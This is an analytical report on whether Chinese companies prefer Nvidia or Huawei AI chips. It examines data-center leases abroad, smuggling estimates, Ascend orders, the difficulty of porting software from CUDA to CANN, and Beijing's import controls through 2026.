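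ByteDance was the main tenant of a data center in Johor, Malaysia, that opened in October 2022, the month of the first American chip controls. In 2026 it planned to use about 36,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips at a site in Malaysia where the hardware would cost more than $2.5 billion. Tencent agreed to lease about 100,000 advanced AI chips in Southeast Asia from the American company Oracle for five years. The deal was worth about $7 billion, or $14,000 per chip per year. Alibaba has been opening data centers in Malaysia and elsewhere, but Huxiu warns against assuming that all of that space holds AI chips or is for training Alibaba's models.

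These deals are large compared with orders for Ascends. Epoch AI counts a B200 as about 2.5 H100s, so ByteDance's 36,000 would supply as much computing power as 90,000 H100s, about a tenth of the output Epoch AI expects from Huawei in 2026. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank whose estimate the Hudson Institute cites, expects Huawei to produce far less, the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 B300s. On that estimate, ByteDance's chips would equal roughly 20 to 60 percent of Huawei's output.

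Tencent and ByteDance chose Nvidia's chips for these foreign data centers even though Washington could cut off their access, as it partly did in November. This is strong evidence that they preferred Nvidia's chips, but Huawei had little to offer abroad before the end of November. Some of the data centers also serve customers outside China, who may ask for Nvidia.

The November rule on remote access showed how much some data centers depended on Chinese tenants. Stan reported in *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (2026) that within days, sellers were offering thousands of B300s meant for data centers that rent to Chinese companies, and rental prices dipped. The president of one online marketplace for AI hardware attributed the sales directly to the rule. While B300s were becoming easier to get outside China, sellers inside the country were asking several times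 the American price.

### Smuggled chips

Smuggling is evidence of Chinese demand for Nvidia chips, because buyers pay extra for smuggled ones. But the size of that demand is hard to estimate from smuggling, since most of the known quantities come from allegations that no court has tested.

Jensen Huang told the Senate hearing on December 3, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," but blamed a complicated supply chain, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026). Mollman's *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (2026) reported that he said Nvidia itself had complied with the export controls. In his opening statement, which Hendrix transcribed, Senator Tim Scott referred to "troubling reports" of diverted chips, but he gave no quantities either.

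Much of the hearing concerned Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia chips for its data centers. American investigators suspect it of diverting some of them to China. Huang testified that Nvidia became suspicious when Megaspeed refused to let its staff inspect some servers, and then stopped supplying the company. Two days earlier, he had told the House that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed "did not divert chips to China". Hanson (2026), in *Jensen Huang shifts Megaspeed defense ahead of Senate testimony*, noticed that Huang's written statement to the Senate described only what he had believed at the time. The Justice Department is conducting a criminal investigation, and the Commerce Department has blacklisted seven companies in Southeast Asia, three of which have Megaspeed in their names. Megaspeed denies the allegations.

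Epoch AI added up the cases that prosecutors and journalists had described by the end of 2025. They came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, but two of them account for nine-tenths of the total:

| Case | H100-equivalents | What is known |
|---|---|---|
| Employees of the server maker Supermicro | About 141,000 | Prosecutors allege the diversion of $2.5 billion worth of chips but state explicitly that $510 million worth of servers reached China |
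| Megaspeed | About 111,000 | The company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, and Nvidia found about 86,000 at its sites |
| Hao Global | 1,776 | A plea deal indicates that the chips probably reached China |

Epoch AI then allowed for false allegations and undetected smuggling. Its median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The range is wide mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling is detected, so Epoch AI considered rates from 10 to 80 percent. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* adds some independent support from trade statistics. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded exporting only $0.6 billion of servers to China.

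If the median estimate is right, smugglers supplied three times as much computing power as all of China's legal H20 imports. Even the low end of the range exceeds those imports. H20 sales therefore understate Chinese demand for Nvidia's chips, because many buyers wanted faster chips than they could legally buy.

### Orders for Chinese chips

Large private companies began ordering Chinese chips in quantity in 2026. The table below combines the ByteDance plan with three other reports. The Information covered the bulk orders for the 950PR. Chen's *ByteDance's reported AI chip orders mark breakthrough for Chinese GPU maker* (2026) covered the orders placed with Iluvatar CoreX, and AsiaAI.FYI's *DeepSeek's Huawei Order* (2026) covered DeepSeek's order.

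| Reported | Buyer | Chip | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | ByteDance | Huawei Ascends | Over 40 billion yuan in 2026 (planned) |
| April 2026 | Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent | Ascend 950PR | Hundreds of thousands of chips |
| June 2026 | ByteDance | Iluvatar CoreX inference chips | At least 50,000 (planned) |
| September 2026 | DeepSeek | Ascend 950DT | 160,000 chips, worth about $2.56 billion |

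If ByteDance spends as much as it planned, it will account for nearly half of Huawei's expected AI chip revenue in 2026. Tom's Hardware reports that Huawei's AI chip revenue was $7.5 billion in 2025, so ByteDance's orders alone could explain the whole increase expected in 2026.

Companies that turn to Chinese chips don't necessarily insist on Huawei's. ServerNews' *ByteDance ведёт переговоры о покупке китайских ИИ-ускорителей Iluvatar CoreX и Baidu* (2026) reports that ByteDance's other main Chinese supplier is Cambricon. Cambricon gained customers in 2025 because Huawei couldn't produce enough chips, Gulf News reported.

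Most of the chips in these orders are for running models. Until late 2025, Alibaba and Tencent used Huawei's best chips largely for that purpose, and Huawei designed the 950PR for it. Customers who tested the 950PR liked its faster responses and its better compatibility with Nvidia's software, according to The Standard. The three internet companies also wanted to offer DeepSeek's new V4 model, which runs on Huawei's chips, through their own cloud services. After DeepSeek released the model, they contacted Huawei about further orders, according to Reuters' *China Tech Firms Scramble for Huawei AI Chips after DeepSeek V4 Launch* (2026).

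Companies still turn to Nvidia for training. Tencent is leasing chips from Oracle to develop models and AI agents. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, said in China Money Network's *China’s AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (2026) that Chinese companies were still training their models on Nvidia's most advanced chips. Another analyst, Poe Zhao, thought Nvidia's chips made the most demanding work faster and easier but were "no longer the only path".

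DeepSeek's order could be the first large exception, since the 950DT is better suited to training than the 950PR. But Huawei may not deliver many of the 160,000 chips before 2027, and together they would supply slightly less computing power than the 36,000 B200s ByteDance planned to use in Malaysia. The order's reported value comes to $16,000 per chip, less than half of what Huawei was quoting for a 950DT that month. DeepSeek may have negotiated a special price, or the estimate may be out of date.

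Orders from state buyers are weaker evidence of preference, because a state body or state-owned telecom operator that buys Ascends may be following policy. Huawei reserved about 100,000 of the 910Cs it made in 2025 for its own cloud business and possibly for state-linked projects, and offered the other 200,000 to customers. The university's H200 tender suggests a preference for Nvidia, because a public institution tried to buy its chips while Beijing was promoting Chinese ones.

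### Scarcity or a change of preference

By December 2026, Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance were moving part of their 2027 Nvidia budgets to Chinese suppliers. Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan ($4.2 billion) on Nvidia chips but was considering moving up to half of its Nvidia budget, according to TechNode's *Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly shift AI chip budgets to domestic suppliers* (2026). The companies may want Chinese chips only because they can't get enough of Nvidia's, or they may now want them for their price, a secure supply or protection from another American cutoff.

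Tencent's plans fit the first explanation better. It had intended to spend $4.2 billion on Nvidia chips in 2027, when Huawei's 950 would no longer be new. It reconsidered after Washington tightened its rules in November, but was still considering keeping at least half of the budget for Nvidia.

Price could explain some of the demand for Huawei's chips, depending on which Nvidia chip they compete with. Huawei's 950PR costs about as much as Nvidia's H20 did and is much faster at arithmetic, though its memory is slower. A company that mainly needs arithmetic could reasonably choose the 950PR even if both were freely available. It probably wouldn't choose the 950PR over Nvidia's B300 at the American price, because the B300 does about twice as much arithmetic per dollar.

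Huawei's selling point is secure supply, because Washington can't halt its sales as it halted sales of Nvidia's H20. But that is little help to buyers who can't get enough of Huawei's Ascend chips.

It is harder to tell how much the fear of another cutoff affects what buyers choose. The November rule made Nvidia chips harder to get and also reminded buyers that Washington could go further, so a company that moved its budget afterwards could have done so for either reason. The internet companies are also investing in their own chips. Alibaba is relying more on its T-Head unit, ByteDance is putting more money into its own processors, and Tencent may spend more with Enflame, a chip designer it backs. This looks like protection against a cutoff, but companies can have other reasons to design chips. Google and Amazon do it too, as Culpium notes, and Washington isn't threatening to cut them off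 from Nvidia.

Better evidence would come from a company that could buy as many Nvidia chips as it wanted, without pressure from Beijing, but no large Chinese company has been in that position since 2022. If such a company canceled its Ascend orders, that would show it had placed them because Nvidia chips were scarce. If it kept ordering Ascends for work that Nvidia's chips would do more cheaply, it probably feared a cutoff. The closest case was the brief return of the H20 in July 2025, when buyers seemed to lose interest in smuggled chips. That suggests they had been short of Nvidia chips, but it doesn't show whether they would have given up Huawei's.

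A second sign that companies had come to prefer Chinese chips would be a shrinking premium for smuggled Nvidia chips even while their supply stayed tight. Through November 2026, the premium was growing. A third sign would be a leading developer training its main models on Huawei's Ascend chips when it could rent Nvidia chips instead.

So far the evidence favors scarcity as the explanation, strongly for training models and less clearly for running them. This supports the critics' premise that Chinese companies would buy from Nvidia, but weakens their warning that Nvidia is losing those customers for good, since the largest of them were still trying to buy its chips after four years of controls. Their preference may not last. Culpium says its writer had never seen a foreign company hold an unassailable position in China in 25 years of covering the industry.

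Huawei plans to rent out its Ascend 950 chips abroad, which could soon show more clearly whether Chinese buyers prefer Huawei or Nvidia. A Chinese company still below the November rule's limit could choose between the two in the same foreign market, without needing an import license from Beijing for either.

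## How far software ties Chinese developers to Nvidia

Developers wrote most of today's AI software for Nvidia's chips, and moving it to Huawei's takes work. If it takes a lot of work, many Chinese companies will keep buying from Nvidia when they can, but those forced to switch may not switch back. Companies that can leave Nvidia easily could return just as easily.

Huawei's counterpart to CUDA, Nvidia's programming software, is called CANN. It dates from 2018 and is far less mature, according to Epoch AI.

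### The layers between a model and a chip

Developers usually describe a model in PyTorch, a framework that works with many kinds of chip. PyTorch breaks the model into operations, such as multiplying two tables of numbers, and passes each one to a kernel, a short program that carries it out on a particular kind of chip. The table below draws on *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (Yu, 2026). CUDA and CANN supply most of what is in the table's bottom three rows.

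| Layer | What it does | On Nvidia chips | On Ascends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | Describes the model as a series of operations | PyTorch | PyTorch with an add-on, torch_npu |
| Serving engine | Shares the chips among many users' requests | vLLM | vLLM-Ascend |
| Compiler and graph tools | Plan a series of operations in advance and combine some of them | TorchInductor, CUDA Graph | ACL Graph |
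| Kernels | Carry out the operations | CUDA libraries or hand-written CUDA code | CANN's library or hand-written AscendC code |
| Communication library | Moves results between chips | NCCL | HCCL |

A model that uses only PyTorch's standard operations is fairly easy to move. The add-on sends each operation to the matching CANN kernel, and the numbers the model learned in training carry over unchanged. The code that developers wrote beneath PyTorch to make the model fast is harder to move. A kernel written in CUDA doesn't run on an Ascend, so someone has to rewrite it in AscendC. *CANN Bench* (2026) explains that the programmer has to decide how to cut the data into pieces, when to fetch each piece from memory and how to share the work between the chip's two kinds of core.

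A poor set of kernels can give the right answers but run slowly. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), from the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute, describes training a DeepSeek model on Ascend 910Cs. In a single training step, the chips it monitored ran 206,503 kernels, about 40,000 of which only converted numbers from one format to another. The chips spent nearly all of the conversion time moving data to and from memory. A "fused" kernel avoids most of these transfers by doing several operations before writing anything back to memory.

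Methods for dividing work among chips don't always transfer either. The institute considered DualPipeV, a training schedule that hides the traffic created when a mixture-of-experts model sends text to its experts, but chose a different schedule. On Huawei's system, that traffic took up only 14.5 percent of communication time. DualPipeV would also have roughly doubled the memory each chip needed for the model's parameters, the numbers the model learns in training, and the Ascends had little memory to spare.

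### Moving one model to Ascend

Yu, a researcher at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, moved two versions of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, one for text and one that also handled images, onto a server with 16 Ascend 910s. Yu was running finished models, not training them.

Neither version would start at first. Yu had to make twelve changes to the source code of vLLM-Ascend, the plug-in that connects the serving engine to Huawei's chips. Many of the faults came from using features together that the plug-in's developers had apparently never tested in combination. The image version, for example, was too large for eight chips, but the software could split each layer across at most eight, so Yu put some layers on one group of eight chips and the rest on another. The plug-in then merged several streams of intermediate results that should have stayed separate, so the model produced wrong output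 without crashing.

Yu also switched off two features that speed up work across several chips because they failed with images. Under sustained load, some kernels caused out-of-range memory errors that stopped the service. Yu could rarely tell the cause from the error messages, so he ran a separate program that checked the service every 30 seconds and restarted it when necessary. The text version worked best with about four streams of requests at once. With six, each stream ran at about a fifth of its earlier speed.

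Both versions eventually worked. The image version scored 57.8 percent on MMMU, a test that combines pictures and text, and at least matched the reference version of the model. Yu concluded that the hardware was capable but that the engineering would cost more than buying the hardware.

These results probably overstate the difficulty for a typical model. Yu tested two demanding models on a single server, used only one release line of the software, and expected later releases to fix several of the faults. The results are still good evidence of what an ordinary user faced in mid-2026 without a team of kernel engineers or close help from Huawei.

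### When switching pays

Lock-in is the expense and lost performance of switching to another supplier. A company that moves from Nvidia to Huawei pays once to port its programs and then every year to maintain them, because a new software version can break a working setup and a new family of models needs new kernels. It also loses performance until its programs use Huawei's Ascend chips as efficiently as they used Nvidia's.

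Suppose Ascend chips cost 30 percent less than Nvidia chips with the same rated performance, but weaker software wastes 10 percent of that performance. A company that switches then pays 0.70 ÷ 0.90, or about 78 percent, of its old computing bill. Suppose also that porting costs $20 million, enough for 50 engineers at $200,000 a year for two years, and that upkeep costs $5 million a year. The table shows the result over three years.

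| Yearly computing bill before the switch | Saved on computing | Porting and upkeep | Net gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $667 million | $35 million | $632 million gain |
| $52.5 million | $35 million | $35 million | None |
| $5 million | $3.3 million | $35 million | $31.7 million loss |

Only the large company would switch. If the software wasted 30 percent of the performance instead of 10, the saving would disappear and no company would gain by switching. A lasting loss of performance therefore holds back companies of every size, whereas porting costs mostly hold back small ones. Small companies would also benefit most from shared code. If published code cut porting to $2 million and upkeep to $1 million a year, any company with a computing bill above $7.5 million would gain by switching.

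How much a company saves by choosing Huawei depends on whether it can buy Nvidia's chips legally. At American prices, it would save nothing by buying Huawei's Ascend chips instead of Nvidia's B300s for the same raw computing power. At the prices Chinese sellers were asking for smuggled B300 servers in late 2026, Huawei's Ascend 950PR was roughly 60 percent cheaper. The restrictions can therefore make switching worthwhile even if Huawei's software doesn't improve.

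Some large companies have moved away from CUDA while they could still use it. CNAS's *Selling AI Chips Won’t Keep China Hooked on U.S. Technology* (2025) points to Anthropic, which first trained its Claude models on Nvidia chips but has since moved most of its computing to other chips, including Amazon's and Google's. Google also trains its Gemini models on chips it designs itself. The think tank infers that Chinese developers, who also have political reasons to switch, can probably do the same. That is plausible for Alibaba or ByteDance, which can spread the cost of switching over a large computing budget, but the American examples are little evidence that a startup could do it.

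### Models trained on Ascends

Engineers measure how efficiently software uses a chip with model FLOPs utilization (MFU), the share of the chip's rated arithmetic capacity that goes into calculations the model needs. The table lists the main cases of developers training or running models on Huawei's Ascend chips.

| Date | Model | Job | Chips | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Huawei's Pangu Ultra MoE | Training | About 6,000 Ascends | Completed; MFU rose from 18.9% to 30.0% |
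| 2025 | DeepSeek R2 | Training | Ascends | Failed; DeepSeek returned to Nvidia |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 | Running | Ascend 950s | Worked on the day of release |
| Mid-2026 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Further training | About 1,000 Ascend 910Cs | Completed; MFU rose from 11.7% to 34.2% |
| July 2026 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Running | 16 Ascend 910s | Worked after twelve patches |
| December 2026 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Running | Ascend 950s | Serving DeepSeek's customers |
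| 2027 | DeepSeek V5 | Training | Ascend 950s | Planned |

Huawei's engineers had a large advantage in training Pangu Ultra MoE because they could design the model to suit the chip. *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025) describes how they chose the model's shape by simulating about 10,000 designs. A version with 61 layers, for instance, trained nearly 15 percent faster in simulation than an otherwise identical one with 66. They also reorganized the traffic between chips and moved some data temporarily out of the Ascends' limited memory. Together with a larger cluster, these changes raised the training speed from 610,000 text fragments per second on about 4,000 chips to 1.46 million on about 6,000, a gain of roughly 60 percent per chip. Many of the same methods raised the MFU of another Huawei model by 35 percent, according to *Pangu Pro MoE* (2025).

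Pangu shows that thousands of Huawei's Ascend chips can train a model with 718 billion parameters. Huawei says the model performs about as well as DeepSeek's R1. An outside developer with a model designed for Nvidia's chips would have to change the design or accept lower efficiency on Ascends.

DeepSeek, the most prominent developer outside Huawei to try training a model on Huawei's Ascend chips, reportedly failed. Epoch AI writes that Huawei sent engineers to help train R2, but they could not complete a training run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. Zhipu, another Chinese developer, announced in January 2026 that it had trained a different kind of model, the image generator GLM-Image, entirely on Ascend chips.

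The Shenzhen institute's project is the best-documented case outside Huawei's own models. The institute took DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a finished model with 1.6 trillion parameters, and trained it further to solve scheduling, transport and similar planning problems. James (2026), in *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*, cites the Shenzhen government as saying that what appears to be the same project used 1,000 Ascend 910Cs. The institute started from an openly available setup with an MFU of only 11.67 percent. Its engineers raised this to 34.22 percent by dividing the model differently among the chips, overlapping communication with calculation and rewriting slow kernels.

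Software improvements this large can partly make up for a shortage of chips. If training speed rises in line with MFU, a developer using the original setup would need about 2,900 Ascends to match 1,000 running the tuned version. But the 34 percent figure doesn't measure how far Ascends still trail Nvidia's chips, because it is a share of the Ascend's own rated speed.

Further training is also a much smaller job than training a model from scratch. *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance* (Feng, 2026) reported in June that Chinese chipmakers had succeeded at running models but were still struggling with training. Huawei claims its chips did part of V4-Flash's training, but DeepSeek has not disclosed which chips it used to train V4, according to AI Proem's *What DeepSeek V4 means for Huawei and Nvidia*.

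V5 would be a much better test. DeepSeek plans to train it mainly on the Ascend 950 in 2027, according to Li (2026), in *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) traces the report to industry sources quoted in a Chinese financial newspaper. DeepSeek could still change its plans, as it did with R2.

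### Models running on Ascends

Huawei has made faster progress with running models. Only Nvidia's software could run DeepSeek's V3 and R1 properly on the day they were released. *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026) reports that CANN, as well as Nvidia's software, could run V4 properly on the day it was released in April 2026. DeepSeek has served some of its own customers on Huawei's chips since that day. Chow and Chen report that, hours after the release, Huawei's engineers explained in a livestream how they had adapted the new chips to V4.

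DeepSeek gave early access to V4 to Huawei but not to American chipmakers, AI Proem reports, and Shan and colleagues write that DeepSeek designed the model partly for Huawei's Ascend chips. Software for AMD's chips at first produced only one or two text fragments per second for each user. Within 26 days, AMD's engineers had made it more than a hundred times faster on the same hardware. One of Nvidia's serving programs had a fault that corrupted V4-Pro's answers for over a week. First-day results thus depend heavily on who got to prepare, and engineers can quickly recover performance lost to immature software if enough of them work on it.

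DeepSeek has since published DeepInfer, the software it uses to serve customers. The October release supports Nvidia's Blackwell chips and the Ascend 950, but all the published speed tests were on Nvidia hardware. Riley (2026) noted in *DeepSeek open-sources DeepInfer, the inference framework behind its production services* that two features that make the output identical from one run to the next also worked only on Nvidia chips.

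The code tuned for Ascends followed on December 1, with figures from two hours of real use. The average request contained about 98,000 text fragments. The median wait for the first fragment of an answer was 277 milliseconds, partly because DeepSeek had already processed and stored most of the input. Each answer then arrived at about 138 fragments per second, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026).

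DeepSeek's revenue figures allow a rough comparison with Nvidia. TMTPost's *DeepSeek开源生产级昇腾推理代码* puts revenue from the Ascend service at 118 yuan (about $18) per chip per hour at off-peak prices. Riley gives $38 per chip per hour for the service in October, presumably on Nvidia's Blackwell, so the Ascend earned nearly half as much. On paper, a Blackwell B200 does about five times as much arithmetic as an Ascend 950 and has twice the memory bandwidth of the 950DT, the version with faster memory. If software had also slowed the Ascend a lot, its revenue would have been well below half of Blackwell's.

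This is encouraging for Huawei, but DeepSeek supplied both figures, and they come from different months and possibly different mixes of requests. They also reflect the work of one of China's most skilled engineering teams. Yu had a very different experience with a similar model on older Ascends.

### Whether coding agents make porting cheaper

AI systems that write code could make it easier to move to Ascends, but at first they were far better at writing CUDA than AscendC. Language models learn from public code, and very little of it is in AscendC. *CANNBot-CAKE* (2026) cites tests in which models wrote a working CUDA kernel on the first try 44 to 53 percent of the time, compared with at most 2.1 percent for AscendC.

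Researchers have found ways around the lack of examples. In *AscendCraft* (Ge and Xu, 2026), a model first writes the kernel in a simpler language and then translates it into AscendC step by step. About 90 percent of the kernels gave correct answers, but only 46 percent were at least as fast as PyTorch's ordinary mode, which runs operations one at a time. *AgenticCANN* (2026) describes an agent that uses a store of knowledge about Ascend chips. The agent succeeded 90 to 100 percent of the time on simple kernels and 56 percent of the time on fused kernels, which developers need in order to reduce trips to memory.

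Agents can now write much larger programs. In *ForgeTrain* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026), an agent wrote complete training software from scratch, without human help, for seven combinations of model and chip, some on Nvidia H100s and some on Ascend 910s. The agent first had to reproduce the results of existing software bit for bit. It could then change the calculations to make them faster, as long as the model still learned equally well. All seven programs had a higher MFU than the software they replaced, by 4.7 to 33.2 percent.

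The agent improved the software for both companies' chips, so it doesn't necessarily reduce Nvidia's lead in performance. But it reduces the cost of porting, the main obstacle for small companies. Agents may also weaken Nvidia's advantage in existing code, because developers can have them write the code that is missing.

### The feedback argument

Critics of the restrictions worry that keeping Nvidia out of China will improve Huawei's software. Developers who can't get Nvidia chips use Ascends and run into slow kernels and faults. Huawei fixes these and learns what its next chips need, which makes Ascends more attractive and brings in more developers. Epoch AI notes that Nvidia gained much of its software lead from this kind of exchange with leading AI companies.

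Nvidia has made a version of the argument. PC Gamer reported in June 2025 that Jensen Huang had said of Chinese researchers, "if they don’t have enough Nvidia, they will use their own". Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally, also claimed that the restrictions were driving former Nvidia researchers to Huawei, though his claim comes from a machine translation of a Taiwanese report. Nvidia was losing billions of dollars in sales at the time, so it had good reason to stress the danger.

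DeepSeek's relationship with Huawei is the best evidence for the argument. Huawei started opening CANN's source code in August 2025, which lets outside developers find and fix faults themselves and share the fixes. On September 30, 2026, DeepSeek released Ascend support for six of its programming tools. One of them, TileLang, is a language for writing kernels with less attention to the details of each chip. DeepSeek had already used TileLang for V4, and according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), it designed the process to allow bit-by-bit checks of the results against hand-written CUDA kernels. With Ascend support, developers can use the same language for Nvidia and Huawei chips, which makes them less dependent on CUDA.

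Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, describe this as a trade between Huawei, which has no leading AI developer of its own to prove its chips, and DeepSeek, which can't buy all the computing power it needs. They expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei's chips and software by 2028, or even 2027. They also call Huawei's CANN software "already mature", whereas Epoch AI puts it years behind CUDA. The two judgments are easier to reconcile if CANN is mature for the models DeepSeek has worked on and much less so for everything else.

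Other developers can now build on this work, because DeepSeek has published its code, which it says it did to help more teams use Chinese chips. Chu (2026) wrote in *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, that developers had for years tuned the software for running large models mainly for CUDA, and that adapting it to Ascends was slow and brought little benefit. Shan and Patel mention pressure to build a fully Chinese supply of chips and software as a cause of this shift, alongside Washington's restrictions.

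Supporters of the restrictions can reply that developers can't improve software for chips they don't have. Huawei couldn't meet demand in 2026, and a few large companies placed most of the known big orders. Yu found few other users to learn from and little public documentation. Even DeepSeek's free code is hard for a small company to use well, because the smallest setup DeepSeek describes as efficient has 128 chips.

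The shortage of Ascend chips probably limits how many developers learn CANN more than it limits CANN's technical progress, because one demanding customer like DeepSeek can expose problems that hundreds of small ones would never run into. But Nvidia's position also depends on the many students, startups and researchers who know CUDA and publish code for it. Huawei can't build a comparable community while most of them have no access to an Ascend chip.

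Many Chinese developers have also kept using CUDA on Nvidia chips that were smuggled into China or rented abroad. These ways around the export controls help keep developers dependent on CUDA. The November 2026 rule on renting chips abroad could, if it works, reduce that dependence.

DeepInfer, the program that DeepSeek built for its own customers, shows how software can start to favor Huawei over the Nvidia chips that Chinese companies can legally buy. At its release, it ran on Huawei's Ascend 950 and on Nvidia's banned Blackwell chips, but not on older Hopper chips such as the H200. A company with licensed H200s can't use DeepInfer, though it can still run V4 with other software, such as vLLM.

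## What Beijing lets companies buy

A Chinese company that can afford Nvidia's chips and has the software to use them still needs its own government's permission to import them. Beijing has given that permission sparingly since 2025 and has published few of its rules. Outsiders know about most of the rules only because officials, executives and traders have spoken anonymously to Reuters, the Financial Times and other news organizations.

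### How Beijing steers purchases

Beijing controls purchases of the H200 mainly through import approval. The National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, decides on purchases case by case, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. Companies have to explain why they need Nvidia's chip rather than a Chinese one, as Feng reported in *Game-changer?* (2026). Officials can also limit how many chips a company buys, what it uses them for and where it keeps them.

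| Instrument | What officials do | How outsiders know |
|---|---|---|
| Import approval | Decide on each company's H200 purchase separately | Unnamed sources |
| Customs checks | Inspect chip shipments at ports and turn away Nvidia products | Unnamed sources |
| Informal instructions | Call companies in to discourage or forbid a purchase | Unnamed sources |
| Rules for state-funded data centers | Require Chinese AI chips | Unnamed sources |
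| List of approved suppliers | Name the companies whose AI chips they favor | Unnamed sources |
| Security and antitrust inquiries | Summon or investigate Nvidia | Official announcements |
| Subsidies | Invest in chipmakers and cut electricity bills for data centers that use Chinese chips | Official announcements for the investment, unnamed sources for the discounts |

China subsidizes both the makers and the buyers of domestic chips. A national investment fund has paid for chip factories and equipment makers since 2014, and its third round, in 2024, raised 344 billion yuan (about $47.5 billion). The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that several provinces were cutting electricity bills by up to half for data centers with Chinese chips. Huawei's Ascend chips use more power than Nvidia's for the same work, so the discount offsets one of their main disadvantages.

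Informal instructions are useful to a government that expects to change its policy, because officials can loosen or tighten them by phone and companies can't challenge them in court. They also mean that Beijing doesn't have to defend a ban in public. *Nvidia rules out Huang's return, forms export compliance panel* (Tao and Chi, 2026), an article in the state newspaper Global Times, reports that on November 17, 2026, the Chinese Commerce Ministry complained that new American rules disrupted "the stability of the global semiconductor industrial chain". That complaint would have sounded odd if China had published its own ban on the H200.

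The secrecy makes any single report hard to trust. But Nvidia has to tell its investors what it sells, and its sales in China have twice stayed very low after Washington reopened the market.

### From self-sufficiency to purchase limits

China was trying to replace foreign chips long before the American controls of October 2022. It set up the national chip fund in 2014. Its 2015 industrial plan, Made in China 2025, aimed for Chinese companies to supply 70 percent of the country's core components and materials by 2025. In 2019, the Financial Times reported, Beijing told government offices to replace their foreign computers and software within three years.

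These policies paid Chinese suppliers or restricted the state's own purchases, but they did not stop private companies from buying Nvidia's AI chips. In early 2025, those companies could still order H20s in bulk, and the threat to their orders came from Washington.

Beijing's approach to private buyers changed that summer. In mid-July, Nvidia announced that Washington would license the H20 again. On July 31, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned the company to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the chip, meaning hidden ways to access or disable it remotely. Nvidia denied that its chips have backdoors. In August, Bloomberg reported that officials were urging companies to avoid the H20, especially for government work.

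The reported purchase ban came on September 17. According to the Financial Times, the Cyberspace Administration told ByteDance, Alibaba and others to stop testing the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip weakened for China, and to cancel their orders. Later accounts often call this a ban on the H20, which officials had been discouraging for weeks. In October the newspaper reported that customs officers were searching shipments at major ports for Nvidia chips.

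Beijing then told state-funded data centers to use only Chinese AI chips, Reuters reported in November 2025. Projects less than 30 percent complete had to remove any installed foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them, while officials would decide case by case on projects that were further along. In December, according to BGR's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Claims The Company Now Has 'Zero Percent'*, the Financial Times described an official list of approved suppliers that included Huawei and Cambricon but not Nvidia.

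Companies seem to have taken the pressure seriously. Even though Washington had lifted its ban on H20 sales, Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth of the chips in the quarter that ended in late October 2025, according to VectorShift, a software company that summarizes earnings calls. At $12,000 each, that is a little over 4,000 chips, less than 2 percent of Nvidia's average quarterly H20 sales in 2024.

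Colette Kress, then Nvidia's finance chief, told investors that sizable orders "never materialized" because of "geopolitical issues and the increasingly competitive market in China", as quoted in Motley Fool's *Nvidia Q3 2026 Earnings Call Transcript, November 19, 2025 (NVDA)* (2025). Competition alone can hardly explain the missing orders, since Chinese companies had rushed to order the same chip at the start of the year. Washington was also partly to blame, because it had asked for 15 percent of the revenue without publishing a rule for collecting it, which held up shipments that summer.

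### The H200 in 2026

In early December 2025, a few days before Trump approved H200 sales, Huang said Nvidia did not know whether Beijing would accept the chip: "We have no clue." Taipei Times (2025) also quotes him as saying that China would not accept weakened chips. If he was right, Beijing was more likely to accept the H200 than the weaker H20.

Beijing sent contradictory signals in January 2026. Reuters reported mid-month that customs officials had told shipping agents the H200 was not permitted, but BGR relays a report from the same month that China had approved the purchase of about 400,000. By May, Washington had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy the H200, but none had received any, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). The January approval may have carried conditions that buyers couldn't meet, or officials may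 have changed their minds.

The first clear easing came in July. The Information reported that officials had told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek they could buy limited numbers of H200s to train models. Approvals might total fewer than 200,000 chips, and Beijing wanted companies to use Chinese processors first for inference. A separate source told Feng and two colleagues about the plan to let Alibaba and others buy the chips.

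Kessler, who oversees US export controls, told Congress on July 14 that "very few" H200s had reached mainland China or Hong Kong. He called the quantity "trivial", according to Quaggin (2026) in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*. Reuters reported the same day that Washington had approved purchases of advanced Nvidia and AMD chips by three more Chinese firms, including a unit of the telecommunications company ZTE.

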